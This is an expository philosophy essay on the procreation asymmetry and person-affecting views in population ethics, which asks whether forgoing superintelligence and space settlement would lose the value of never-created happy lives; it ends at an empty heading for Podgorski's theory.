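# The procreation asymmetry, person-affecting views and the value of flourishing futures never created

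## What the question is and the terms it needs

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live and who those people will be. Deciding whether to have a child is a choice of this kind, and so is setting climate policy. A much larger one is whether to ever build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. With superintelligence, and if all went well, humanity could settle many star systems and fill them with flourishing people. Nearly all of those people would never exist if humanity never built superintelligence. Whether their absence is a loss depends on whether creating happy people is good in itself, and philosophers have disagreed about that for more than fifty years.

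### The astronomical waste argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost while humanity stays on one planet. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10¹³ stars. Very advanced technology might extract 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated human minds at a time. If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ per second. Bostrom also made an estimate without simulated people. Ten billion biological humans around each star would make 10²³ people, and the loss would still exceed 10¹³ lives per second.

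Bostrom argues that raising the chance of ever settling space matters far more than hurrying to do it, because galaxies last for billions of years while human decisions can shift the date of settlement by years or decades. By his reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. He defines an existential risk as one that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A permanent refusal to build superintelligence could fit the second description, but only if humanity could not settle the stars without it. If people would get there anyway, some thousands of years later, then forgoing superintelligence is a delay, which matters little on Bostrom's arithmetic.

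The argument's empirical premise is that a vast number of people could exist and that their lives would be worth living, which Bostrom considers a weak assumption, since most people think current lives are typically worthwhile. Its moral premise is that each such life, once added, makes the world better. Without the moral premise, it doesn't follow that the absence of 10³⁸ people is a loss. Bostrom acknowledges that his argument "presupposes" an aim of maximising total well-being, and he separately considers someone who cares only about people who exist anyway, for whom the stakes are what those people might gain. He also extends the argument beyond utilitarianism, to views that value relationships, character or beauty, and to views on which extra lives count for somewhat less as numbers grow, but all of these still treat an additional good life as a gain.

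### Welfare, and whose existence depends on the choice

Welfare here means lifetime welfare, or how well or badly a person's whole life goes. Richard Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, place the zero level at a life that contains nothing good or bad for the person living it, or exactly as much good as bad. A life above zero is worth living, and one below zero is bad, or miserable. Someone can be ill for years and still have a life well above zero. Nobody can measure welfare as precisely as the numbers in the following examples suggest, and they are used only to show the structure of a choice.

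Teruji Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, calls people necessary if they exist under both of two options and contingent if they exist under only one. Everyone alive at the moment of decision is necessary. Most people in the next few generations are contingent, even though humanity will go on having children either way. Derek Parfit pointed out that a couple who conceive at a different time have a different child. Any large policy changes the timing of countless conceptions, and after several generations the entire population probably consists of different people than it otherwise would have. A decision about superintelligence would surely have the same effect. The people of the 2300s in a world without superintelligence are therefore contingent too, because they would be different individuals from the people of the 2300s in a world with it, as well as fewer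 in number.

### The total view

On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in it, whoever has it. For an outcome X containing N people with lifetime welfare levels w₁ to w_N:

V(X) = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N = N × Q

where Q is the average level. A world of 100 people at level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5 both come to 1,000 and are equally good. The formula also ranks creating a new person at level 100 above raising an existing person from level 1 to level 100, because the first adds 100 and the second adds 99. Nothing in the sum records whether a person was going to exist anyway. This is how the total view supplies the premise that Bostrom needs: each settler with a life above zero adds something, and there would be an enormous number of settlers.

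The same feature produces the view's best-known difficulty, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. For any world, however good, there is a better one with a larger population whose lives are all barely worth living, because enough small positive numbers will exceed any fixed total. In *Population axiology*, Hilary Greaves surveys the alternatives and finds a serious objection to each. She also describes impossibility theorems, which prove that no ranking of populations can satisfy every condition in certain sets, even though each condition is compelling on its own. An unwelcome implication is therefore not enough to reject a theory without checking whether its rivals have worse ones.

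### Narveson's slogan and McMahan's asymmetry

The main challenge to the premise began as a defence of utilitarianism. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Jan Narveson (1967) answered critics who thought that the theory obliges people to have as many children as possible, provided the children would be more happy than miserable. He replied that utilitarians want everyone who exists to be as happy as possible, not to have as many happy people as possible. Leaving aside effects on others, a couple who have a happy child have not increased anybody's happiness, since the child did not exist before. Yet he also held that a couple who can foresee that their child would be miserable have a duty not to have it. At the end of the article, he said that a universe with people in it is not, as such, morally better than one without.

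Narveson's slogan came in a second article, in 1973. Greaves quotes it: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Decades later, Narveson reported that he had long since abandoned utilitarianism but still held that parents do not benefit a child by creating it, because nobody exists beforehand to receive the benefit. So a person can hold the idea without accepting utilitarianism, the theory it was meant to protect.

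The slogan leaves out people whose lives would be miserable. Jeff McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, covered both cases in one formulation, which he called "the Asymmetry". If a person's life would be worse than no life at all, that is a strong moral reason against creating them. If it would be worth living, that "provides no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason" for creating them. McMahan thought this was the common-sense view. It is now called the procreation asymmetry, and Johann Frick, in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends the strict form, which omits the words in brackets.

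Those bracketed words matter a great deal to Bostrom's argument. If the reason to create a happy person is a millionth as strong as the reason to give an existing person the same amount of welfare, and such reasons add up across people, then 10³⁸ forfeited lives per century still count as much as 10³² would at full strength. Only the strict asymmetry, on which there is no such reason at all, makes the number of possible people irrelevant. Chappell and colleagues similarly conclude that, on a moderate version of the asymmetry, ensuring a good long-term future remains very important because so many lives are involved.

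In a later paper, McMahan divided the asymmetry into two claims. The first is that if the bad in a life would outweigh the good, people have a reason not to create that life, and even to prevent it. The second is that a life being worth living does not, on its own, give anyone a reason to create it, though there is no general reason not to. He found the two claims compelling but extraordinarily hard to justify.

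Accepting one claim does not commit anyone to the other. A defender of the total view accepts the claim about bad lives and rejects the claim about good ones. Someone could also hold that the welfare of contingent people never matters, whether their lives are good or bad. Elliott Thornley calls this a symmetric view in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* and tests it with a case in which Nikita imposes a small burden on people who exist anyway to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. The symmetric view implies that she acts wrongly, which is hard to believe. This is a large part of why philosophers who want to discount happy contingent people usually still count miserable ones. The claim about good lives is enough to undo the astronomical waste argument. If the claim about bad lives is added, any miserable people in a settled galaxy would also count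 against settling it.

A second distinction is between versions of the asymmetry about reasons and versions about value. McMahan and Frick write about moral reasons for action. Chappell and colleagues state a version about value, on which creating people with negative welfare is bad but creating people with positive welfare is not good. A person could think that a universe full of happy people would be far better than a thinly populated one and still deny that anyone has a reason to bring it about. On that view, forgoing superintelligence might leave the world enormously worse without anyone having acted wrongly. The version about value implies that the absence of the happy settlers does not make the world worse.

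As Greaves observes, if adding a happy person makes the world better, there is presumably some moral reason to do it, even if other considerations easily override that reason. Anyone who accepts that the addition is an improvement but denies that there is any reason to make it has to explain why the usual connection between the two fails here. Avoiding that burden is one motive for neutrality, the claim that adding a person with a life worth living makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

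### Who counts on a person-affecting view

The asymmetry is a single principle that leaves most choices undecided. Person-affecting views are meant to settle more of them. On the most familiar version, what matters is the welfare of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, so, all else equal, people may create happy people but never have to. Other versions differ on whose welfare counts, and Greaves shows what follows from each.

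- Presentism counts only people alive now. Suppose that the next century's population, none of them yet alive, will have either blissful lives or hellish ones: a presentist has to rank the two outcomes as equally good.
- Necessitarianism counts only necessary people. Suppose that a couple can stay childless, have a child who flourishes, or have the same child in worse health at slightly less trouble to themselves. Because childlessness is an option, the child is contingent, and only the couple's trouble counts in choosing between the other two.
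- Actualism counts everyone who ever actually exists, including future people. Suppose that either a blissful population or a mediocre one, made up of different people, will come into existence. If it turns out to be the mediocre one, the actualist has to call that the better outcome, since the blissful people are not actual.

Greaves considers all three views deeply implausible for reasons like these, and notes that presentism has few if any serious defenders. The views also give different answers about superintelligence. Presentists count the roughly eight billion people now alive, and necessitarians count almost the same group, adding only the children who will be conceived too soon for the decision to affect whether they exist. For an actualist, the answer depends on what humanity goes on to do. If humanity builds superintelligence and settles the stars, the settlers' happiness counts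 in favor of having built it, but if humanity refuses, the settlers never exist and their happiness doesn't count. Actualism is therefore of little help in deciding whether to build it.

### Forgoing superintelligence is not extinction

Much of the literature on the value of the future is about human extinction, and its conclusions do not automatically apply to a decision to forgo superintelligence. Thomas separates two effects of an extinction event such as an asteroid strike. About eight billion people would die, and perhaps 10¹⁶ or more future people would never exist. Under the asymmetry, the absence of those future people does not count against extinction, but the deaths alone are more than enough to make it a catastrophe on any of the person-affecting views above.

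If humanity forgoes superintelligence, neither happens in that form. The eight billion people alive today go on living and have children. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, expect more than ten billion births this century, none of which requires superintelligence. Thornley describes a future in which Earth supports ten billion people per century until it becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, a total of 10¹⁷ lives without anyone leaving the planet. Such a future might be possible without superintelligence, or some other disaster might destroy humanity long before then.

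Even that long future on Earth is tiny compared with Bostrom's figures. At 10¹³ lives per second, his cautious biological estimate, a settled supercluster would match all 10¹⁷ lives in under three hours. So if forgoing superintelligence means never leaving Earth, a defender of the total view has to regard it as almost as great a loss as extinction, relative to what might have been. On a person-affecting view, the two losses differ greatly. Extinction kills everyone who counts, whereas forgoing superintelligence kills nobody by itself and deprives those people only of what it would have done for them within their lifetimes, including any lengthening of those lifetimes.

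## Why not creating a happy person is held to be no loss

If humanity forgoes superintelligence, the people who would have settled other star systems never exist, so none of them is ever deprived of anything. Many philosophers conclude that their absence is not a loss. The usual argument has two premises:

1. One outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone.
2. Existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing.

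Suppose a couple could have a happy child but decide not to, and their decision affects no one else. By premise 2, never existing is not worse for the child. The outcome is not worse for anyone else either, so by premise 1 it is not worse overall.

Philosophers call premise 1 the person-affecting restriction. It is appealing because, if someone calls an outcome worse, it seems fair to ask whom it is worse for, and odd to hear that it is worse for nobody. *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (McMahan 2024) gives the argument for premise 2. If existing were better for a person than never existing, then never existing would be worse for that person. But if the person had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom it could be worse.

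Likewise, if an outcome can be better only by being better for someone, creating the child does not make the outcome better. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) points out that neutrality about adding happy people follows from these assumptions.

### The same argument applied to a miserable person

The premises apply whether or not the child would be happy. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that creates someone called Zeke without making anyone else better or worse off. Zeke would have sixty years of suffering and no happiness. By premise 2, existing is not worse for Zeke than never existing, so by premise 1, pressing the button does not make the outcome worse. But almost everyone thinks that pressing it would be terrible. As it stands, the argument supports indifference to all contingent people, happy or miserable,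 rather than the procreation asymmetry.

One repair is to make premise 2 asymmetric. On a view Caviola and colleagues call asymmetric comparativism, a bad life can be worse for a person than never existing, but a good life can't be better. They cite the philosopher Jacob Nebel, who has argued that this is much more defensible than it looks. Still, the view needs an explanation of why McMahan's argument blocks the comparison for good lives but not for bad ones, because if Zeke had never existed, there would have been no Zeke for whom that was better.

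McMahan keeps premise 2 and gives up the restriction. He argues that creating Zeke is *bad* for Zeke, though not *worse* for him, because his life contains so much that is bad in itself, and that this best explains why there is a reason not to create him. Anyone who denies that there is such a reason must deny it even where neither euthanasia nor suicide could spare the person decades of agony, and McMahan finds that impossible to believe.

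Someone who wants to keep the asymmetry can then amend the restriction so that an outcome may be worse either by being worse for someone or by being bad for someone. Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, notes that a principle of this kind implies both halves of the asymmetry. Creating a miserable person is bad for that person, while leaving a happy person uncreated is neither bad nor worse for anyone. But he also gives a case that the principle handles badly. Suppose you can create either a person who lives for twenty happy years or a different person who lives for sixty. If you create the person with the shorter life, that life isn't bad for them, nor is it worse for them than never existing. The amended principle therefore gives no objection to the choice, though many people think there is a reason to create the longer life.

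A more basic worry is that if a life can be bad for someone without being worse for them than never existing, it is natural to think a life can also be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. Defenders of the amended principle need a reason to count only the bad. A common proposal is that a miserable person who is created can complain, but when a happy person is not created, no one exists to complain.

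### Whether existence can benefit someone

Some philosophers reject premise 2 and give never existing the same value for a person as a neutral life. A life at level 50 is then 50 units better for the person than never existing, so not creating them is a loss to them. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, explain why this causes trouble for contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Almost any principle affects who comes into existence. If everyone it leaves uncreated has as strong an objection as a person forced to live a neutral life, almost every principle can reasonably be rejected. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns concludes that even everyday activities would be wrong. This is a serious problem for a theory that lets each individual raise objections, but much less of one for the total view, which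 only requires finding the option with the largest total well-being.

In a paper published after his death, Derek Parfit argued instead that coming into existence can be good for a person even though it is not better for them than never existing. He combined this with the Wide Person-Affecting Principle, on which one outcome is in one way worse than another if it would benefit people less. If a person is added to the world at level 60, that world contains a benefit that a world without them lacks, since the life is good for the person who has it. The world without them is therefore in one way worse, even though it is worse for nobody. On this proposal premise 2 is true but no longer matters, because the restriction should have been about how much outcomes benefit people rather than whether they are worse for someone.

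Beard and Kaczmarek use Parfit's idea against Finneron-Burns, who holds that an act can wrong only people who exist at some time, because only they can bear burdens. They reply that avoiding burdens is at most half of what people have an interest in, and that the other half is receiving benefits. A miserable person would regret having been created, which counts against creating them, and Beard and Kaczmarek see no reason why a happy person's gladness at having been created should not count in favour. The relevant interests are those the person has in the outcome where they exist, so the argument does not require attributing interests to people who never exist.

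The parallel is persuasive as a claim about value. But Beard and Kaczmarek also hold that failing to create the happy person is "a kind of harm" to them, and can wrong them. Parfit's principle doesn't imply this. It compares how much two outcomes benefit people, and an outcome can contain fewer benefits without anyone in it being deprived. Parfit never settled whether an act can be wrong if it wrongs nobody. The astronomical waste argument doesn't need this stronger claim, only that the settlers' lives would make the outcome better.

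A defender of the asymmetry can reject Parfit's principle and insist that benefits matter only to people who would otherwise lack them. This position is coherent, but it is very close to the conclusion the original argument was supposed to establish.

### Whether parents' freedom supports the asymmetry

Most people's confidence in the asymmetry probably comes less from these premises than from ordinary thoughts about having children, such as that a couple who could raise a happy child do nothing wrong if they choose not to have one. The philosopher Christian Piller relied on this kind of thought when he objected to the claim that more lives are better than fewer. He argued that people think destroying human life is forbidden, but not that creating it is obligatory.

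In *The No Duty No Good Fallacy*, Chappell replies that the absence of a duty to do something doesn't show that doing it has no value. Nobody has a duty to give a kidney to a stranger, but nobody infers that saving dialysis patients has no value. Most people also think they may keep much of their money while children die of malaria, but they don't conclude that the children don't matter. In each case, there is no duty because of the burden on the person who would have to act.

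Having a child is a very large burden. Chappell suggests that pregnancy alone may demand more than giving up a kidney, and the parent then faces either years of raising the child or the pain of giving it up for adoption. People also have a strong claim to decide what happens in their own bodies and to their genetic material. These considerations would rule out a duty to procreate even if every happy life were a great good.

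If this explanation is right, the reason to create happy people should be apparent when creating them is no burden. Chappell tested this in an earlier paper with a case called A Distant Realm, which the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"* quotes. A colony of flourishing people will pop into existence in an otherwise inaccessible place unless you pluck and eat a particular apple. Chappell finds it clear that you have good reason to leave the apple alone, and he takes this to refute the asymmetry. Some defenders of the strict version will not share his reaction. People who do share it might be responding to the colony's culture or achievements rather than to each member's happiness. A case with one extra person instead of a colony would be a better test, though the intuition is probably weaker there.

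On another explanation, happiness is good, but no one has to pursue it. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw, whose argument McMahan's paper answers, holds that we always have a reason to prevent suffering, but have a reason to produce pleasure and other goods only if someone desires them. Merely possible people have no desires, so the happiness they would have gives no one a reason to create them.

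McMahan's counterexample is an infant who has no desires about its future. Someone can ensure now, without sacrificing anything, that if the infant reaches thirty it will have substantially more good in its life. There seems to be a reason to do so, although the infant doesn't desire that good. Belshaw's view also implies, alarmingly, that an infant's future pleasures can't offset even minor pains, since infants cannot have the required desires. Belshaw accepts that, considering only the babies themselves, we should not start their lives, and should end them if they have started. He believes other people's interest in having children overrides this, but McMahan reasonably doubts that this interest could justify inflicting uncompensated suffering on an infant.

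An academic whose paper Chappell had cited raised a different kind of objection to his argument. The critic worried that an influential movement would teach people to regard having children as morally good, when moralised views of procreation have contributed to the subordination of women. Chappell answered that people can recognise kidney donation as good and still leave the decision entirely to the individual. The political concern seems fair, but it bears on how to treat prospective parents. The critic did not claim that valuing happy lives creates a duty to have children, and took no position on whether adding a happy life is neutral.

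Which explanation is correct matters a good deal for the decision about superintelligence. If couples have no duty to have children because pregnancy and parenthood are so demanding, we can infer little from their freedom about a settled galaxy, since nobody alive today would have to bear or raise 10³⁸ children. People alive today would face other burdens, such as the danger that superintelligence might pose to them. Those burdens could be a decisive reason not to build it, but they wouldn't show that the settlers' lives would have added nothing.

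### A weaker asymmetry

McMahan now rejects the asymmetry's claim about happy people. He thinks there is a moral reason to create someone whose life would be good, though it is weaker than the reason not to create someone whose life would be equally bad.

His view uses a distinction between two ways of affecting people. A *comparative* benefit or harm makes a person better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. A *noncomparative* benefit or harm is a good or an evil in the life of a person who would otherwise not exist. It is good or bad for them, but not better or worse. McMahan treats a good and an evil as equal in size if a person could rationally be indifferent between having both and having neither. For goods and evils of equal size, he ranks the reasons from strongest to weakest:

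1. the reason not to inflict a comparative harm
2. the reason not to inflict a noncomparative harm
3. the reason to confer a comparative benefit
4. the reason to confer a noncomparative benefit

The reason to avoid creating a person who would suffer is as strong or nearly as strong as the reason to prevent an existing person's suffering, because suffering matters about as much whether or not its victim would otherwise have existed. The reason to create a happy person is substantially weaker than the reason to benefit an existing person, because an existing person who misses a benefit is worse off for missing it. This view explains much of the asymmetry's appeal, including the sense that helping existing people comes first, without implying that there is no reason at all to create happy lives.

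McMahan thinks most people reject the claim that there is any reason to create people just because they would be well off. They much more readily accept a reason to create a better-off person instead of a different, worse-off one. But McMahan admits that it is hard to see how the second reason could be stronger, since creating a happy person where there would have been nobody produces some good instead of none, while choosing the better-off person only produces more good instead of less.

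The view may also imply what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls a sadistic conclusion. Suppose harms weigh twice as much as benefits. A life with 15 units of good and 10 of bad is worth living, but it scores 15 − 20 = −5. A hundred such lives score −500, while one life with 100 units of bad and nothing good scores only −200. There would then be stronger reasons against creating a hundred people with lives worth living than against creating one person in torment. McMahan believes he can resist this result, and still considers his view the most plausible available.

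*Saving Lives vs Creating Lives* (Chappell 2022) defends a similar view, that we have "impersonal" reasons to create good lives and additional reasons, directed at particular people, to help those who already exist. Paying for extra births is therefore no substitute for paying for bednets that protect children from malaria. Chappell also accepts that enough weak reasons can add up to an overwhelming one, so on a view like this, forgoing superintelligence could still be an immense loss. Flourishing settlers would contribute much more to that loss than settlers whose lives were barely worth living.

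### What surveys have found

Philosophers who defend the asymmetry often start from the claim that it is common sense. The economist Dean Spears tested this claim in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (2019) with American participants recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read about a happy couple who had two children and were unsure whether to have another, and judged whether various facts counted morally for having the child, against it, or not at all. One fact was that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and another was that it would have an especially bad one.

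In two versions of the study, with 232 and 186 participants, about 74% and 75% treated the good life as a reason in favour of having the child and the bad life as a reason against. Only 12.5% and 15.1% gave the answers that fit the strict asymmetry. Aaron (2022), who reports these figures in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, doubts that they mean what Spears took them to mean. Participants may have thought that a happy child would bring joy to its siblings. Since the couple were undecided, learning that the child would be happy might also have removed a worry about illness, or offset some of the reasons against having it. A believer in the strict asymmetry could accept all of this, and would have had no obvious answer to choose in the survey except "reason in favour".

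Aaron also points to two further studies, with 239 and 264 participants, in which Spears gave each person a single quality of life for the child, from 0 to 10. Even at the highest level, only about 47% counted it in favour of having the child. This share may be much lower than in the earlier studies because everyone in those studies judged both a good life and a bad one, and the contrast made the good life count for more. Those who saw the bad life first were more likely to count the good life as a reason. Spears takes this order effect as a sign that reflection weakens the asymmetry, partly because it appeared mainly among people who did poorly on a short test of reflective thinking. In one of the later studies, he gave half the participants this test before asking about the child, and they were more likely to count a very good life in favour. The test is three arithmetic puzzles with tempting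 wrong answers, so it is a rather indirect way of making people think harder about procreation.

Caviola and colleagues asked about value more directly, in two of their nine experiments on Americans. Participants imagined adding one person to a world and rated the result from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The new person was at +100, the best happiness imaginable, at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, or exactly neutral. One experiment had 157 participants and used a world of a million neutral people. The other had 369 participants, who imagined either an empty world or one with ten billion neutral people. The average ratings were:

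| World before the addition | Happy person added | Neutral person added | Miserable person added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One million neutral people | 5.06 | 4.23 | 3.08 |
| Empty | 5.64 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| Ten billion neutral people | 4.74 | 4.04 | 3.14 |

If participants had held the strict asymmetry, they would have rated adding the happy person at about 4. Instead, they judged that the happy person improved every world by roughly as much as the miserable person worsened it, and Caviola and colleagues found no significant difference between the two effects. Participants may have held a milder asymmetry if the effects are measured from the rating for the neutral person instead of from 4. In the world of a million, happiness then adds 0.83 and misery subtracts 1.15, and misery also has the larger effect in the other two worlds. But the difference was still not significant when Caviola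 and colleagues controlled for the neutral ratings. In the second experiment, participants could also answer that the question made no sense or that they didn't know, and fewer than 2% did.

Participants gave suffering more weight than happiness when they judged whole populations. On average, 474 participants said that about 75% of a world's 1,000 people would have to be happy for its existence to be better than its non-existence. Some of them answered a parallel question about the share of happy time in each life, with almost the same result. The questions described happiness as similar to falling in love and unhappiness as similar to torture, so participants may have just thought torture was more intense. When Caviola and colleagues made both experiences mild and specified that they were equally intense, 278 participants gave averages of 60% to 62%, or about 1.5 happy people for each unhappy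 one. The most common answer was 51%, so many participants weighed the two equally.

Caviola and colleagues mention preliminary studies in which participants wanted a higher ratio of happy to unhappy people when asked whether to press a button that creates a population than when judging the population's value. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the average was roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. That is far above 1.5 or even 3, which suggests that people's judgments about the value of a population are a poor guide to what they think anyone should do.

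The experiment closest to the question of settling space gives the total view little support. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 participants to compare civilisations that would last millions of years on several Earth-like planets, with no overcrowding or shortage of resources. When the civilisations were happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, with an average rating of 5.12, where ratings above 4 favour the larger population. The rating fell to 4.33 for ten million against one million, and to 3.71 for ten billion against one billion, a slight preference for the *smaller* civilisation. When the civilisations were unhappy, the preference for fewer people grew stronger as the numbers rose. Some participants' comments suggest they still worried about crowding despite the instructions, so the reversal may not reflect a view about the value of happy lives.

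Other answers are hard to defend on any theory. In another experiment, participants tended to prefer a population of 1,000 people at happiness level −100 and 1,000 at −90 to one with only the 1,000 people at −100, apparently because the extra people raise the average. But when Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms about adding unhappy people who are less unhappy than average, participants said it was bad.

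*Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, by Reinstein, summarises two evaluations of this work obtained by The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence in the finding that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because he expects people's answers to depend on which other populations they can choose from. He also suspects that the 75% figure is partly an effect of wording. If Caviola and colleagues had asked what share of *unhappy* people would make a world negative overall, participants might also have given a high figure, which would mean that they weigh happiness and suffering equally. The other evaluator complained that the scale forces people to think in a utilitarian way, and that an average of conflicting opinions may not match anyone's opinion. Reinstein found no follow-up studies and recommends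 repeating the experiments around the world with different wording.

Surveys like these cannot show whether creating a happy person is good. In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears (2022) agrees, and says his aim is to test whether a robust and widely shared intuition lends the asymmetry credibility. On that question, the evidence counts fairly strongly against the strict version, at least among Americans who take online surveys, since a substantial share of them see a happy life as a reason to create someone or as an improvement to the world. Spears also argues that "alleged intuitiveness is all the Asymmetry has". Aaron agrees that several defences take the intuition for granted and only try to fit it into a consistent theory, but Frick more ambitiously tries to derive the asymmetry from the idea that acting well towards people means acting for their sake.

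## Two explanations of the asymmetry: complaints and conditional reasons

A defender of the asymmetry still needs a reason to count the misery in a possible life but not the happiness. Frick adds that, since everyone accepts that there are reasons to benefit people who exist, a defender must explain why the benefit of a good life gives no reason to create the person who would receive it. Philosophers have mainly started either from the complaints that people could make about what others did to them or, as Frick does, from an analogy with promises.

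### Adding up complaints

The simplest complaint theory is the harm minimisation view, which the philosopher Michael McDermott developed. Thomas sets it out as a procedure for choices whose results are certain:

1. List the people who would exist under each option.
2. For each person in an option, find the available option that would be best for them, and measure how far they fall short of it. An option in which they don't exist counts as zero for them. The shortfall is their complaint.
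3. Add up the complaints of everyone who exists under the option.
4. Choose the option with the smallest total.

Suppose a couple could have a child with welfare 10, and the choice makes no difference to anyone else. If they have the child, it could not have been better off, so it has no complaint. If they don't, it doesn't exist, and step 3 leaves it out. Both totals are zero, so the couple may do either. If the child's welfare would be −1 instead, the child falls one unit short of the zero it would get by not existing, and the couple ought not to have it. Both halves of the asymmetry follow. The procedure gives a more surprising answer about a group of three:

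| Welfare of the people created | Total complaint if the couple create them | Total complaint if they don't | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Either is permissible |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | Don't create |
| 10, 10 and −1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 | Don't create |

The three children would have 19 units of welfare between them, but the rule still forbids creating them. The happy children have no complaint, and complaints can't be negative, so their happiness never compensates for the third child's misery. Likewise, any miserable people in a settled galaxy would count against settling it, however happy everyone else was.

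A complaint theory can use the zero in step 2 even if, as McMahan argued, never existing cannot be better for anyone. It can treat living a bad life that one need not have had as a separate ground for complaint, which doesn't require comparing that life with never existing.

A more serious worry is that the procedure counts how far people fall short of their best option but ignores how far they rise above their worst. A reversed procedure would add up everyone's grounds for gratitude, measured from their worst option, and pick the option with the most. This would invert the asymmetry. The couple would be obliged to create the child at 10, who would have ten units to be grateful for, but free to create the child at −1, because neither option would contain any gratitude. The two procedures always agree when there are only two options and the same people exist in both, so everyday choices of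 that kind can't show which procedure is right.

Pummer mentions an objection of this kind, and Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, explicitly states the assumption that there is a moral reason to avoid complaints but none to promote gratefulness. This assumption is very close to the asymmetry it is supposed to explain. It does have some appeal, since it seems natural to think that we have to answer to people we have treated badly, and rather odd to think that we should seek thanks.

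Harm minimisation also goes wrong when there are more than two options. Thomas borrows a case from the philosopher Jacob Ross:

- Option 1: Adam exists with welfare 10.
- Option 2: Adam and Eve both exist with welfare 20.
- Option 3: Adam exists at −200 and Eve at 100.

Option 2 looks clearly best, and the rule selects it over either of the others when only two options are available. With all three available, Eve has a complaint of 80 against option 2, because she could have had 100. Adam's complaint against option 1 is only 10, so the rule requires option 1. Eve is therefore not created, because a third option was available that nobody should ever choose.

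### Horton's theory and lives that could have been better

The philosopher Joe Horton avoids this result by asking which complaints are reasonable. Thornley, in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, explains the theory and then tests it. Leaving aside consent and an exception for circular cases, a person can reasonably object to an act if some alternative meets four conditions:

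- It would have been better for that person.
- It would have given a greater total of welfare to the people who exist at the time of the objection.
- The total it would have given to the people who would exist under it is greater than the total that the chosen act gives to the people who exist at the time of the objection.
- Nobody could reasonably object to it.

On Horton's theory, an act is wrong if anyone, at any time, can reasonably object to it. In Ross's case, Eve can no longer object to having 20, because the option that gives her 100 would leave her and Adam with −100 between them. The theory also seems to permit creating the group at 10, 10 and −1, at least if the three are born and die together. The miserable child would have been better off not existing, but the three have 19 units between them and would otherwise have had none, so the child's objection fails the second condition.

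The third condition needs careful wording. Thornley thinks it is most naturally read as comparing what the two acts would give to the people who would exist under the alternative. Suppose Amy has a wonderful life whatever you do, and you can also create an enormous number of people with welfare of −500. The alternative is to create nobody, in which case only Amy exists and her welfare is the same. So on this reading the alternative fails the condition, none of the people in agony can reasonably object, and creating them is permissible. Horton told Thornley that he had intended the wording in the list above, which gives each person in agony a reasonable objection.

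Thornley's main objection applies to this clarified version. He calls it the problem of improvable-life avoidance, and his sharpest case has three options:

- Option 1: Amy exists with welfare 1.
- Option 2: Amy and Bobby both exist with welfare 49.
- Option 3: Bobby exists with welfare 100.

Bobby can reasonably object to option 2. He could have had 100 in option 3, which is more than the 98 that he and Amy have in total in option 2, and nobody could object to option 3. Amy cannot reasonably object to option 1, because only option 2 is better for her, and Bobby can object to that. Horton's theory therefore permits options 1 and 3 and forbids option 2. But if you may create Amy with a barely good life, it is hard to believe that you may not give her a far better one and also create Bobby with an equally good one. The theory forbids option 2 even if Amy and Bobby would each have a million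 units in it, as long as Bobby could have had two million and one in option 3.

Horton had already defended a milder version of this verdict, in which Amy and Bobby would have only 1 unit each in option 2. The verdict conflicts with the principle that if one act is permissible, another that is better for some people and worse for nobody is too. Horton rejects the principle because of a case in which you can create nobody, create Amy with 1 unit or create Amy with 100. A defender of the asymmetry will say that creating nobody is permissible and creating Amy with 1 unit is wrong.

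Thornley replies that the verdict about Amy and Bobby could be implausible even if the principle is false. He also points out that Horton's counterexample works only if a good life is better for Amy than not existing. Defenders of the asymmetry should be wary of that claim, since accepting it makes it hard to deny that people ought to create happy lives when doing so requires no sacrifice from them. Horton has since offered Thornley a revised principle that doesn't depend on the claim, but Thornley's first reply still applies.

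Thornley considers one more defence Horton could give, that it might be slightly wrong to create Amy at 99 if she could have had 100. In that case Amy loses a unit for nothing, whereas Bobby can get his extra 51 units only if Amy never exists. A complaint theorist can't count Amy's absence as a loss, since an absent Amy has no complaint, which is why the verdict seems wrong to anyone who doesn't already hold the theory.

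### Podgorski's theory and lives that could have been worse

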